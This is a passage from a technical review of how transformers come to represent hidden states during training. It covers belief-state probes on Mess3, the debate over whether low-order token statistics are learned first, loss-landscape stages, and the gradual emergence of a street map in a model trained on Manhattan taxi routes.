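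He measured two quantities at each of the first 1,000 steps and at frequent intervals after that:

- Excess loss on 1,024 held-out sequences, relative to the ideal observer's loss on the same sequences.
- Probe error, which is the mean squared error of a linear probe that reads beliefs from the final layer, also on held-out sequences.

Both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws, in all 16 runs. The probe error settled into this pattern after a short time and then fell continually, with no plateau followed by a sudden drop. The reconstructed fractals grew steadily sharper.

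A power-law curve, like the example near the start of this reference, has no single step at which the encoding appears. Any onset depends on the choice of floor, and how abrupt it looks depends on the choice of horizontal axis.

Whether a network appears to have finished improving also depends on the scale used to plot its loss. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers trained on combinations of Mess3 and similar processes reached their minimum loss within about 1,000 steps, while Farrugia-Roberts found improvement lasting 10 million. These results do not necessarily conflict, because *Beliefs in feedback* tested its networks only every 1,000 steps, and most of its final losses were within the precision of its estimate of the minimum, a few thousandths of a nat. Farrugia-Roberts plotted excess loss on a logarithmic scale, which makes much smaller improvements visible. The networks and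 training settings also differed.

At these small values, the excess loss sometimes fell below zero. A network can beat the ideal observer by luck on a particular set of 1,024 sequences, though not on average over all the sequences the process could generate. Farrugia-Roberts also smoothed the main curves slightly and published the unsmoothed versions, which show the same trends.

He describes the link between the two curves as a correlation and does not claim that better representations caused better predictions. In Mess3, the curves should fall together if the network's output follows its encoded belief. A small error in the belief would then cause a proportional error in the next-token probabilities, and the excess loss grows roughly with the square of that error. The probe error is also a squared error, so halving the error in the belief would cut both measures to about a quarter, and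 their power laws would have the same exponent.

Farrugia-Roberts does not test whether the exponents match. He notes that each curve seems to have several stretches with different exponents, and that establishing true power laws would take more careful analysis. A process like RRXOR would be a stricter test of the link between representation and prediction, because its belief states contain more information than the next-token probabilities.

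### A smooth curve over a changing representation

The overall form of the activations can change even while probe error falls steadily. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side (three copies of Mess3 and two of another small process) and gave every combination of their outputs its own token. They trained the network on the resulting 432 tokens, with no indication that each stood for five outputs.

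A network trained on several hidden processes could track the probability of every combination of their states, which would take 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which would take 10. At the start of training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. This number fell below 10 early in training, then rose to 11 and settled there, close to the 10 needed for separate tracking. Throughout these changes, the error in reading each process's belief state from the activations fell steadily along with the loss.

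A variant of the experiment added noise by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so the beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. When the noise was heavy, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the lost information. This is one of several cases, discussed in the next section, in which a network first learns a simpler approximation.

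### One hundred million steps

Farrugia-Roberts continued one Mess3 run to 100 million steps. The probe error fell for about the first 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to be levelling off by the end. The linear encoding of the beliefs therefore became slightly less accurate with further training.

Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching the best encoding it could realise, which is close to the ideal one but not identical to it. If the network had been gradually approaching the ideal observer, the error should have kept falling. He illustrates this explanation with a small geometric model.

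Collect the network's activations on a large fixed set of sequences into one long vector h(n), where n is the training step. Let a be the point that this vector approaches as training continues, and let b be the exact encoding of the correct beliefs. The model assumes that the squared distance to a falls as a power law, with positive constants A and E:

‖h(n) − a‖² = A n^(−E)

The probe error corresponds to the squared distance to b, not to a. Writing d for the difference b − a and expanding the square gives

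‖b − h(n)‖² = A n^(−E) − 2 (h(n) − a) · d + ‖d‖²

Early in training, the network is much farther from both points than they are from each other, so the first term dominates and the error falls roughly as a power law. Very late in training, the first two terms vanish and the error levels off at ‖d‖².

The middle term determines how the error changes in between. If the network approaches a from the side on which b lies, it passes near b on the way, so the error drops below its final level and then rises again as the network continues towards a. The error is below its final level whenever (h(n) − a) · d is greater than half of A n^(−E).

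The size of the dip is easy to calculate if the angle φ between h(n) − a and d stays constant. Let r be the remaining distance to a, and D the length of d. The error is then

r² − 2rD cos φ + D²

For angles below 90°, the error is smallest when r = D cos φ, where it equals D² sin² φ. At 60°, the error falls to 75% of its final level before rising, and at 30° it falls to 25%. At 90° or more, the error falls to its final level without first dropping below it.

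Farrugia-Roberts devised the model about 50 million steps into training, after seeing the error rise, and used it to predict the levelling off before it appeared. This is some evidence for the model, although many others would also predict that the error eventually stops rising. When he assumed a constant angle and fitted the remaining constants to the data, the model did not match the curve quantitatively. He concludes that the activations may not follow a strict power law as they approach their final form.

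The model also simplifies the measurement by using the distance between two points in a fixed space, whereas a probe fitted to the current activations can correct for any rotation, stretching or shift. The gap d would therefore have to be a distortion that no linear map can undo.

The reversal comes from a single seed, and Farrugia-Roberts plots only the probe error for this run. If the excess loss kept falling after the reversal, the network was getting better at prediction while its belief states became harder to recover with a linear probe. If the loss also rose, the network was getting worse at prediction, perhaps because training continued at a fixed learning rate. Other features also become harder to recover late in training, but the causes may differ.

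### Why attention cannot simply apply Bayes' rule

Under the model's assumptions, the network can get close to the ideal encoding but can't match it exactly. One reason may be that each Bayesian update depends on the result of the previous one, while attention processes all the earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, calculated the beliefs that attention could produce under this restriction. In the first layer, the vector that an earlier token contributes depends only on that token and its position, not on the other tokens around it. The closest equivalent to a belief update is to start with the long-run probabilities and add a separate correction for each token:

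constrained belief = P(state) + Σ [P(state | one token) − P(state)]

Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, wrote in a July 2025 progress report that the ideal observer forms its belief from the sequence as a whole, while the constrained one can only add up what it learns from individual positions.

In Mess3, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step into the past, because the process may have changed state since. With x = 0.05, the factor is 0.85. An A in the current position adds 0.517 to the probability of state 1, so an A one position earlier adds 0.439. The table compares the sums of these corrections with the correct beliefs.

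| Tokens so far | Correct belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 1.289, −0.145, −0.145 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.514, 0.630, −0.145 |

The sum is correct after one token, but after two it falls outside the triangle, so its entries are no longer valid probabilities. For the ideal observer, the second A adds only 0.125 to the probability of state 1, because the first A has already made that state very likely. Adding the separate corrections counts much of the same evidence twice.

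Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After the attention part, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs instead of the correct ones. The attention weight on a token n positions back was close to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, whatever the token was. Attention added vectors that pointed towards the corners of a triangle, with one corner for each of the three tokens. They found the fractal with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation without using the correct beliefs, so the fractal did not come from fitting a probe to those beliefs.

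The MLP after the attention part then transformed this fractal into one that closely matched the correct beliefs. An MLP cannot bring in information from other positions, so it has to correct the double counting using only the sum it receives.

Piotrowski and colleagues also used the theory to predict when one attention head would not be enough. If x is greater than 1/3, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign with distance. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. As expected, networks with one head failed to form the correct geometry and predicted less well, while networks with two heads succeeded by using one for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

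These results make a small permanent gap between the realisable and ideal encodings plausible, because an MLP of limited size may only approximate the necessary bending. They do not prove that the gap exists in Farrugia-Roberts's network. The constrained equation matched the activations best for values of α between 0.2 and 0.6, but his network was trained with α = 0.85. It also had four layers, so later attention layers could use the results of earlier ones to come closer to updating step by step. Repeating the long run with larger networks would help to test the explanation, because if limited capacity causes the gap, the probe error should level off at a lower value as the networks grow.

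## Whether token statistics are learned before hidden states

A network may start with simple statistics of the tokens and infer hidden states only later, even if probe error falls smoothly throughout training. The idea comes from work on images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers first rely on means and covariances and use more complicated statistics only later in training. They called this the distributional simplicity bias.

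For sequences, the relevant statistics are the frequencies of n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. Let q₀ be a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token, and let qₖ be the best predictor that uses only the last k tokens. The low-order-first hypothesis is that a network's outputs first come closest to q₀, then to q₁, which uses pairs, then to q₂ and so on, and that the network computes a hidden state only after these stages.

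It would count against the hypothesis if the network's outputs matched the predictors out of order, or went straight from q₀ to hidden-state predictions. It would also count against it if a probe could recover more about the hidden state from the network's activations than could be inferred from the last token, while the outputs still matched q₁.

### The stages in Mess3

The table shows how the predictors differ on the Mess3 process. It gives their probabilities after three short sequences, calculated with the usual settings, and their average loss once enough tokens are available.

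| Predictor uses | A, after A, A | B, after A, A, B | B, after B, A, B | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.099 |
| Last token | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.858 |
| Last two tokens | 0.756 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.813 |
| Last three tokens | 0.756 | 0.392 | 0.680 | 0.798 |

A predictor that tracks beliefs and one that sees only the last two tokens both give A a probability of 0.756 after two As. The last two sequences distinguish these predictors because both end in A, B but have different first tokens. A belief tracker matches the bottom row on all three sequences, and its loss falls slightly further as sequences get longer.

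Experiments on Mess3 cannot show the first stage, in which a network learns token frequencies, because Mess3's three tokens are equally common. A network that has learned their frequencies gives the same outputs as one that has learned nothing.

To date the stages, experimenters run the same sequences through each checkpoint and measure how far its outputs are from those of each predictor. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

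D = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where p is the checkpoint's distribution over next tokens and q is the predictor's. Suppose a checkpoint responds to two As with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Its divergence is 0.0016 nats from the last-token predictor and 0.0081 from the two-token predictor, so it is closer to the first. Averaging over many sequences gives one curve per predictor, and the lowest curve at each step identifies the stage.

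Outputs alone don't show whether the last stage involves a hidden state. In a ten-token Mess3 sequence, a complete table of the 19,683 possible nine-token contexts would give exactly the same predictions as a belief tracker. Distinguishing the two requires probes, or tests on contexts missing from the training data.

### Markov chains learned in context

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) report the clearest stages of learning in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. They drew a new random table of these probabilities for every sequence. The tokens are fully visible, so the hidden state is the table, which the network has to estimate from the sequence so far.

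The best strategy is to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. If token i has occurred N times with a successor, and token j followed it c times, the estimated probability of j is

(c + 1) / (N + number of possible tokens)

For example, after the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, this gives 2 a probability of 4/5. A simpler strategy that counts only how often each token has occurred would favour 1, because it makes up four of the seven tokens.

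Edelman and colleagues found that the networks learned in three stages. The networks first gave all tokens equal probability, then used the frequencies of single tokens in the sequence, and finally used the frequencies of pairs. The loss dropped quickly, stayed near the level of the single-token strategy for a long time, and dropped again. Around the second drop, the networks' predictions diverged less from the pair strategy and more from the single-token strategy. A network with three heads per layer, trained on chains in which each token depends on the previous two, went through a fourth stage.

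They also tested whether the single-token stage helps the network reach the next one. When they changed the training data so that token frequencies carried no information, the networks learned the pair strategy much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data. The simpler solution seems to delay the better one. The first stage is also not necessary, since networks largely skip it when it offers no benefit.

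Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training lingers at these strategies. The gradient of the average loss can be written as

∇L = E⟨p_θ − p, ∇ ln p_θ⟩

where p_θ holds the network's probabilities for the next token, p holds the true ones, and E is an average over chains and sequences. Suppose the network ignores everything but the last k tokens, in the sense that ∇ ln p_θ depends only on those tokens and the chain. The errors it makes by ignoring earlier tokens then average out, and the gradient depends only on whether its predictions are right given the last k. If they are, the gradient is zero, although a better predictor exists.

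Varre and colleagues studied solutions that predict the next token from shorter runs of tokens than the task requires. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the gradient at these solutions approaches zero as sequence length and weights grow toward infinity. In practice the gradient is small but not zero, so training slows near these solutions but eventually moves past them. When they trained a network on four-token statistics, its loss plateaued at levels matching the losses of these solutions.

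However, the condition is strict. A network that already makes some use of earlier tokens still receives a signal to use them better, so its learning need not pause. The argument therefore explains how stages could occur but doesn't show that they are inevitable.

### Artificial text and the Pythia models

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on language models. They counted tokens and token pairs in the Pile, the training text for the Pythia models, and used the counts to generate artificial text. One set matched the Pile's token frequencies but was otherwise random, and another also matched its pair frequencies. They then measured the loss on each set for checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

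A network that relies only on token pairs should predict the pair-based text as well as possible. Once it starts to predict the longer patterns of real text, its predictions on the artificial text should get worse. Its loss on the artificial text should therefore fall and then rise, and this should happen earlier for text based on single tokens.

The loss on artificial text generated from single-token statistics reached a low point first, followed by the loss on text generated from token-pair statistics, both between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,024 before falling again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, since the larger models could by then infer the statistics of an artificial sequence from the sequence itself. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss began to fall from earlier to later tokens within pair-based sequences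 only after step 8,000. Changing the seed or lengthening the learning-rate warm-up had little consistent effect on the loss curves.

The evidence is weaker for longer runs of tokens. The loss on text based on three- and four-token runs did not rise again, although the three-token loss flattened at about the expected time.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to runs of up to five words. They calculated the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints gave to words in ordinary sentences absent from the training data, then correlated these with the words' n-gram probabilities. The correlations peaked first for the shortest runs and later for longer ones, and those for shorter runs fell as those for longer runs rose. The pattern held for transformers and for two other designs, Mamba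 and RWKV. From step 80 onwards, networks of all three designs trained on the same data agreed closely (r ≥ 0.93).

One of their measurements, of how similar each word's meaning was to the meanings of the words before it, fits a strict ordering less well. This similarity relates more to the topic of a sentence than to any short run of words. The networks' predictions correlated with it after only 10 to 100 steps, and one version of the measure peaked at about the same time as three-word runs. Similar words also tend to be common words, so frequency may explain part of the correlation, but the result suggests that networks can pick up broad features of the context while they are still fitting short runs.

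In natural text, it is also hard to tell whether the length of a token sequence affects when a network learns it. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for more research on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first. A pair of tokens can never be more common than either token in it, so shorter sequences tend to be more frequent. Barez and colleagues note that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence, but that researchers rarely make them at realistic scale because of the cost. Edelman and colleagues' altered chains are a small-scale example of such a change.

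### Stages marked by the loss landscape

All these comparisons require the experimenter to choose the predictors in advance. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead divided training into stages using a measure that isn't tied to any particular skill or statistic, then looked for what had changed in each stage.

The measure is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how the loss behaves when the weights change slightly. A loss landscape is degenerate at a point if some changes to the weights leave the loss the same. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at a minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

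V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c and m are constants and λ is the LLC. With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so V is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter at the bottom and gives λ = 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate landscape, and it can also be read as a simpler network.

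Computing these volumes directly is impossible for a model with millions of weights. Hoogland and colleagues instead start from a checkpoint and change the weights in random steps, biased towards low loss and towards the starting point. If the average loss rises little, the landscape is degenerate and the estimated LLC is low. In theory, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss. A checkpoint in mid-training is not at a minimum, but the estimates were stable when the bias towards the starting point was strong enough.

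They applied this to a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs, trained on part of the Pile. They placed the boundaries between stages where the LLC curve briefly levelled off.

| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns pair statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common runs of three and four tokens |
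| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token; the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They rely on previous-token heads, which formed in the stage before and mark each token with the one that preceded it. As the induction heads formed, the model became better at using earlier text in its predictions.

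The model learned pairs before longer runs, which fits the hypothesis, but the stages overlap. Its outputs came closest to pair statistics at about step 900, when they were still 0.3 nats short of the best possible match. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably, so a later mechanism can start to form while the model is still fitting short runs. Training with other seeds gave similar stages, though Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other networks develop the same way.

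Induction heads copy patterns and need not represent any hidden state. A second network in the same study, with about 50,000 parameters, comes closer. Each of its sequences contained pairs of inputs and outputs linked by a hidden vector t, with

y = t · x + noise

and the network had to predict the next y. For about the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict values near zero, which is the best guess without knowledge of t. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the earlier pairs in the sequence, which carry the information about t. So here too the network learned the best context-free prediction before it made use of the hidden variable.

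### The same test on hidden Markov data

Few studies have compared checkpoints with low-order predictors on data with known hidden states. The closest is Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained a transformer and an LSTM (a network that reads tokens one at a time) on a process with four possible tokens whose hidden state is that of a single quantum bit. No ordinary hidden Markov process with finitely many states can generate the same data.

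After each epoch, Riechers and colleagues fitted one linear map from the activations of all layers to the correct beliefs, and another to the beliefs of an approximation that remembers only the last three tokens. The error for the correct beliefs fell by more than 80% within 20 to 40 epochs, while the fit to the approximation stayed poor throughout. They conclude that the networks do not merely learn a tractable approximation of the process.

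This result is weaker evidence against the low-order-first hypothesis than it appears. The approximation has 64 states, one for each possible run of three tokens, so a good fit requires the activations to keep all 64 runs linearly separate. A network could make the same predictions as the approximation without doing this. Riechers and colleagues also tested only runs of three tokens, so their curves would not show a brief stage based on single tokens or pairs. They did not compare the networks' outputs with the approximation's predictions.

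*How transformers learn structured data* (2024) compared transformers' predictions directly with the best possible ones, using data generated by a hidden tree. The tokens are the tree's leaves, and symbols higher up create correlations between leaves that are further apart. Because the tree is known, belief propagation can compute the best possible predictions, and restricted versions of it can compute the best predictions from only some of the correlations. During training, the transformers' predictions matched these restricted versions one after another, from short-range to long-range correlations. This supports the idea that models learn increasingly complex statistics, but each intermediate stage is itself inference about hidden symbols in a simplified tree, so fitting simple statistics and inferring hidden states may not be separate phases.

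### Is the belief geometry there from the start?

The main alternative to the view that networks learn low-order statistics first is that an encoding of beliefs exists almost from the beginning and sharpens while the network is still fitting short token sequences. Farrugia-Roberts's Mess3 training runs seem to support this alternative, since the probe error and the excess loss fell together without a pause. If a network stopped at each low-order predictor in turn, its loss should flatten at each one.

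But Mess3 is a poor process for telling the two accounts apart. A network that used only the last token would place every belief at one of three points, one in each of the fractal's largest triangles. Using the last two tokens would give nine points, and using the last three would give 27. Learning longer and longer runs of tokens would therefore look exactly like a fractal that sharpens gradually, which is what Shai and colleagues and Farrugia-Roberts observed.

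Short runs of tokens also account for most of what the probe measures. By direct calculation, the last token alone explains 82% of the variation in the correct beliefs after three tokens, and the last two explain 95%. The residual stream carries the current token even before training, so a probe on an untrained network may already recover much of the belief geometry. This would not be evidence that the network is tracking beliefs.

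Transformers may also take a route that neither account describes. An untrained attention head spreads its attention almost evenly, so the easiest early strategy could be to count tokens across the whole sequence, as in Edelman and colleagues' second stage. Counting helps in Mess3 because the process tends to stay in the same state. A network could start by counting and gradually learn to give recent tokens more weight, without ever matching the last-token predictor.

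Sequences with the same ending, such as AAB and BAB, could distinguish these possibilities. A last-token predictor responds identically to both, while a counting strategy favours A after AAB and B after BAB. A belief tracker gives B a probability of 0.392 after one and 0.680 after the other. If a probe could tell the two beliefs apart while the model's outputs were still the same, that would clearly support the alternative. None of the studies described here reports this comparison across checkpoints.

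### A process without pairwise correlations

A better test would use data in which the frequencies of single tokens and pairs don't help prediction. In RRXOR, where every third bit depends on the two before it, no bit is correlated with any other single bit. The best possible losses are also easy to calculate.

| Bits the predictor sees | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Last one | 0.693 |
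| Last two | 0.637 |
| Last three | 0.628 |
| A very long history | 0.462 |

A predictor given only two bits can't determine where the groups of three begin, so it can only predict that the next bit will follow the rule, which happens two thirds of the time. A third bit helps slightly, but three bits give only 28% of the available improvement. The rest depends on determining where the groups begin, which is part of the hidden state.

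If the network learns low-order statistics first, it should at some stage give the rule-following bit a probability of about two thirds regardless of earlier bits. If it builds belief states directly, its predictions should depend on the position within the group as soon as they improve on chance. Unlike in Mess3, the first useful statistic here involves three bits, so a coarse belief encoding cannot reduce the loss using single tokens.

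Nobody seems to have done this test. Shai and colleagues did not compare the outputs of their RRXOR checkpoints with those of predictors based on short runs of tokens. Repeating their training run with closely spaced checkpoints should be practical.

Processes with even less low-order information may be too hard to learn. In *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024), Hu, Liu and Jin built one in which most tokens are random and only occasionally reveal the hidden state, which depends on a long history. Transformers struggled to predict its next token, while recurrent networks succeeded. But when the training data included the correct beliefs about the hidden states, transformers learned to infer them for all the processes tested. The transformers therefore probably struggled because next-token prediction gave them too little information about the hidden state, not because they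 couldn't represent it.

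## A street map in a model trained on taxi routes

Coarse and exact information are easy to separate when the hidden state is a position on a map. Many street corners allow the same turns, so a taxi's rough position can be enough to predict its next turn, but following the taxi over a long route requires its exact location. One study has measured both kinds of information during training, in a transformer that learned from routes through Manhattan.

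### The model and the case against its map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They generated routes by starting at a random intersection and making 3 to 100 random legal moves. Each training sequence includes the origin and destination, followed by the moves as compass directions such as N or SW, and an end token. It doesn't include coordinates or the intersections along the way.

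Vafa and colleagues used a transformer based on GPT-2, with 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it for one pass over 91 million routes. It did very well on the usual tests. Its top-ranked move was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy. They still judged its map incoherent.

- Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations. In half the cases, the model gave a continuation reasonable probability after one route but not after the other.
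- The map they reconstructed from the model's own routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.
- When they replaced 75% of the model's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, only 51% of its routes were valid.

### What the finished model represents

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations. They computed a feature for each intersection by averaging the residual stream over many visits and subtracting the overall average. To read the taxi's position on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was correct on at least 90% of held-out visits for 99.6% of intersections.

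They also tested whether the model uses these features. In their "teleportation" test, the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the feature for its true intersection and added the feature for another intersection, from which a different move led to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the move that was right for the false position in more than half of the trials.

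A separate code, which they call the goal compass, represents the direction to the destination as an angle in a plane of the residual stream. When they set this angle, the model travelled in the chosen direction with a median error of 18°. When they removed the plane, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of routes that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

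Beckmann and colleagues trace the model's failures to overlap between the intersection features. Just 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variance of the 4,516 features, so many of them point in similar directions. The signal for the current position weakens late in a long route if the destination is still far away, which is rare in the training data. Noise can then make another intersection's feature the strongest, and the model may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Adding the correct feature after every move cut the share of test routes with an illegal move from 8.5% to 2.7%.

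The model's routes are still as faulty as Vafa and colleagues reported, but the fault seems to lie mostly in keeping track of position, not in the stored map. In all 146 pairs of routes sampled from the continuation test, the activations at the end of each route identified the right intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

### Twelve checkpoints

To study training, Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on the same random routes for 300,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. The network has 48 layers but a residual stream of only 384 numbers. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had used the same architecture for the Manhattan task in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. The main indicators were as follows.

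- **Legal moves.** They pass each intersection's average activations through the network's own readout and count any move with a probability above 3% as legal. An intersection scores only if the whole set of moves is right. Always guessing the most common set would score 9.6%.
- **Compass error.** This is the angle between the direction they set and the direction the taxi travels. A random direction would give 90°.
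- **Location.** This is the share of intersections that the nearest-average method identifies correctly on at least 90% of held-out visits. They also report it with a threshold of 50%.
- **Teleportation.** This is the share of intersections for which the edit succeeds in more than half of the trials.

| Step | Legal moves | Compass error | Location, 50% threshold | Location, 90% threshold | Teleportation |
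|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4% | 86.9° | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 1.4% | 0.4% | 12.4% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 20.4% | 3.8% | 26.5% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 43.5% | 8.8% | 32.6% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 80.4% | 21.8% | 50.3% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 96.6% | 40.4% | 57.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 99.6% | 71.1% | 53.1% |
| 30,000 | 99.3% | 18.6° | 100% | 95.1% | 66.7% |
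| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 100% | 97.6% | 66.7% |
| 110,000 | 99.2% | 18.3° | 100% | 99.1% | 77.9% |
| 200,000 | 98.9% | 18.5° | 100% | 99.3% | 82.6% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 100% | 99.6% | 88.1% |

Beckmann and colleagues conclude that representations of legal moves and goal direction mature before those of precise location. Linear interpolation between checkpoints gives rough estimates of when each change was 10% and 90% complete.

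| Indicator | 10% of total change | 90% of total change |
|---|---|---|
| Compass error | Step 160 | Step 1,450 |
| Legal moves | Step 330 | Step 1,900 |
| Location, 50% threshold | Step 430 | Step 4,200 |
| Location, 90% threshold | Step 1,700 | Step 25,500 |
| Teleportation | Step 350 | Step 153,000 |

Legal moves reach their 90% mark before location does, by about 2,300 steps with the looser threshold for location and about 23,600 steps with the stricter one. The checkpoints can't show which began to rise first, because legal moves and location at the 50% threshold both first rise clearly above their floors at step 700.

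The comparison also favours legal moves. The legal-move test uses activations averaged over many visits, which removes much of the noise, whereas the location test uses activations from a single visit to identify an intersection. Some of the delay may therefore be due to this noise rather than to missing information about the map. Scoring legal moves visit by visit would make the comparison fairer.

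The early teleportation scores are hard to interpret because the edit can succeed without an exact position. The typical intersection has only two exits, so a feature that conveyed only the legal moves would lead to the right choice about half the time. At step 50, the edit succeeded in 31% of trials on average, compared with 14% without the edit, although the location score was almost zero. The later rise to an average of 84% is better evidence that the network uses exact positions.

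Beckmann and colleagues chose the layer for each indicator from the finished network and used it at every checkpoint. If location first became readable at another layer, they would have dated its appearance too late. The order in which the indicators appeared also comes from a single training run.

### Why a coarse position could come first

The 4,516 intersections in the position code have only 104 different sets of legal moves. Identifying one of 4,580 equally likely intersections takes 12.2 bits of information, but identifying one of 104 sets takes at most 6.7 bits.

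Suppose two distant intersections both allow only north and east. Because the routes are random, the best prediction for the next move is nearly the same at both, apart from the influence of the destination. A network that confuses the two therefore predicts that move almost as well as one that doesn't. If the taxi then goes north, it may reach a corner with a west exit in one case and an east exit in the other, and the confusion makes the network's predictions worse. Training on the next move therefore teaches the network to represent the right set of moves, while much of the training signal for telling the intersections apart comes from later predictions. Rofin and colleagues found a similar division in Othello, where the signal from the next move did not help build the encoding of squares irrelevant to that move.

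The compass doesn't need an exact position either. If the destination is 20 blocks north, placing the taxi one block too far east changes the direction by only about 3°. Another of Vafa and colleagues' models, trained only on shortest paths, has a compass without a precise representation of location. Beckmann and colleagues could steer this model with a median error of 26°, but its location score was only 12.7% at the 90% threshold.

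The geometry of the position code during training fits this account. The table shows the average angle between each intersection's feature and its nearest neighbour, the number of dimensions that hold 90% of the variance, and the share of features closer to the average for their own set of legal moves than to that for any other set.

| Step | Angle to nearest feature | Dimensions | Closest to own set |
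|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4° | 1 | 32.2% |
| 700 | 21.8° | 34 | 62.6% |
| 3,000 | 29.3° | 115 | 96.4% |
| 10,000 | 38.6° | 167 | 98.3% |
| 45,000 | 45.5° | 194 | 95.2% |
| 300,000 | 46.4° | 204 | 89.0% |

The features kept spreading out over the first 45,000 steps, while their grouping by legal moves peaked around step 10,000 and then loosened slightly. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the network first groups intersections by their legal moves and then separates them within each group. The first value in the last column is partly a result of how the measure is defined, because each set's average includes the feature being compared with it, so an intersection with a unique set of moves always passes.

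A more direct test would examine which intersections get confused with each other. If the network groups intersections first, an intersection misread at step 1,500 should usually be mistaken for one with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found this pattern in the large finished model, where the grouping makes most small errors harmless, but they do not report it for the early checkpoints.

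The order may also depend on how hard the exact position is to compute. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers on random walks on a regular grid, all required to end at a fixed point. There too, position and elapsed time determine the whole future, but predicting the next step takes less information. Even so, the finished networks encoded the coordinates immediately after the first attention layer. Computing coordinates on a regular grid only requires adding up the moves. That doesn't work on Manhattan's irregular streets, so exact position may take longer to learn there.

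### Learning where the streets lead

A complete map also has to record which intersection each move leads to. Beckmann and colleagues trained a linear probe for each compass direction to predict the feature of the next intersection, then tested the probes on starting intersections not used to fit them. Accuracy rose from 12.3% at step 700 to 59.4% at step 10,000 and 82.6% at the end of training, still well below the accuracy for legal moves and location. Since the features also encode geography, some of this accuracy may come from probes learning a general shift, such as one block north.

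A second test gave a different curve, which shows how much the result can depend on the test. The researchers inserted an intersection's feature into an artificial prompt, added a move, and checked whether the correct next intersection was among the five features that grew most. Success peaked at 59.3% at step 30,000 and fell to 32.2% by the end of training, while the probe's accuracy kept rising. The researchers trust the probe more, and hypothesize that the network's use of past positions changed in a way that made the artificial prompt less effective.

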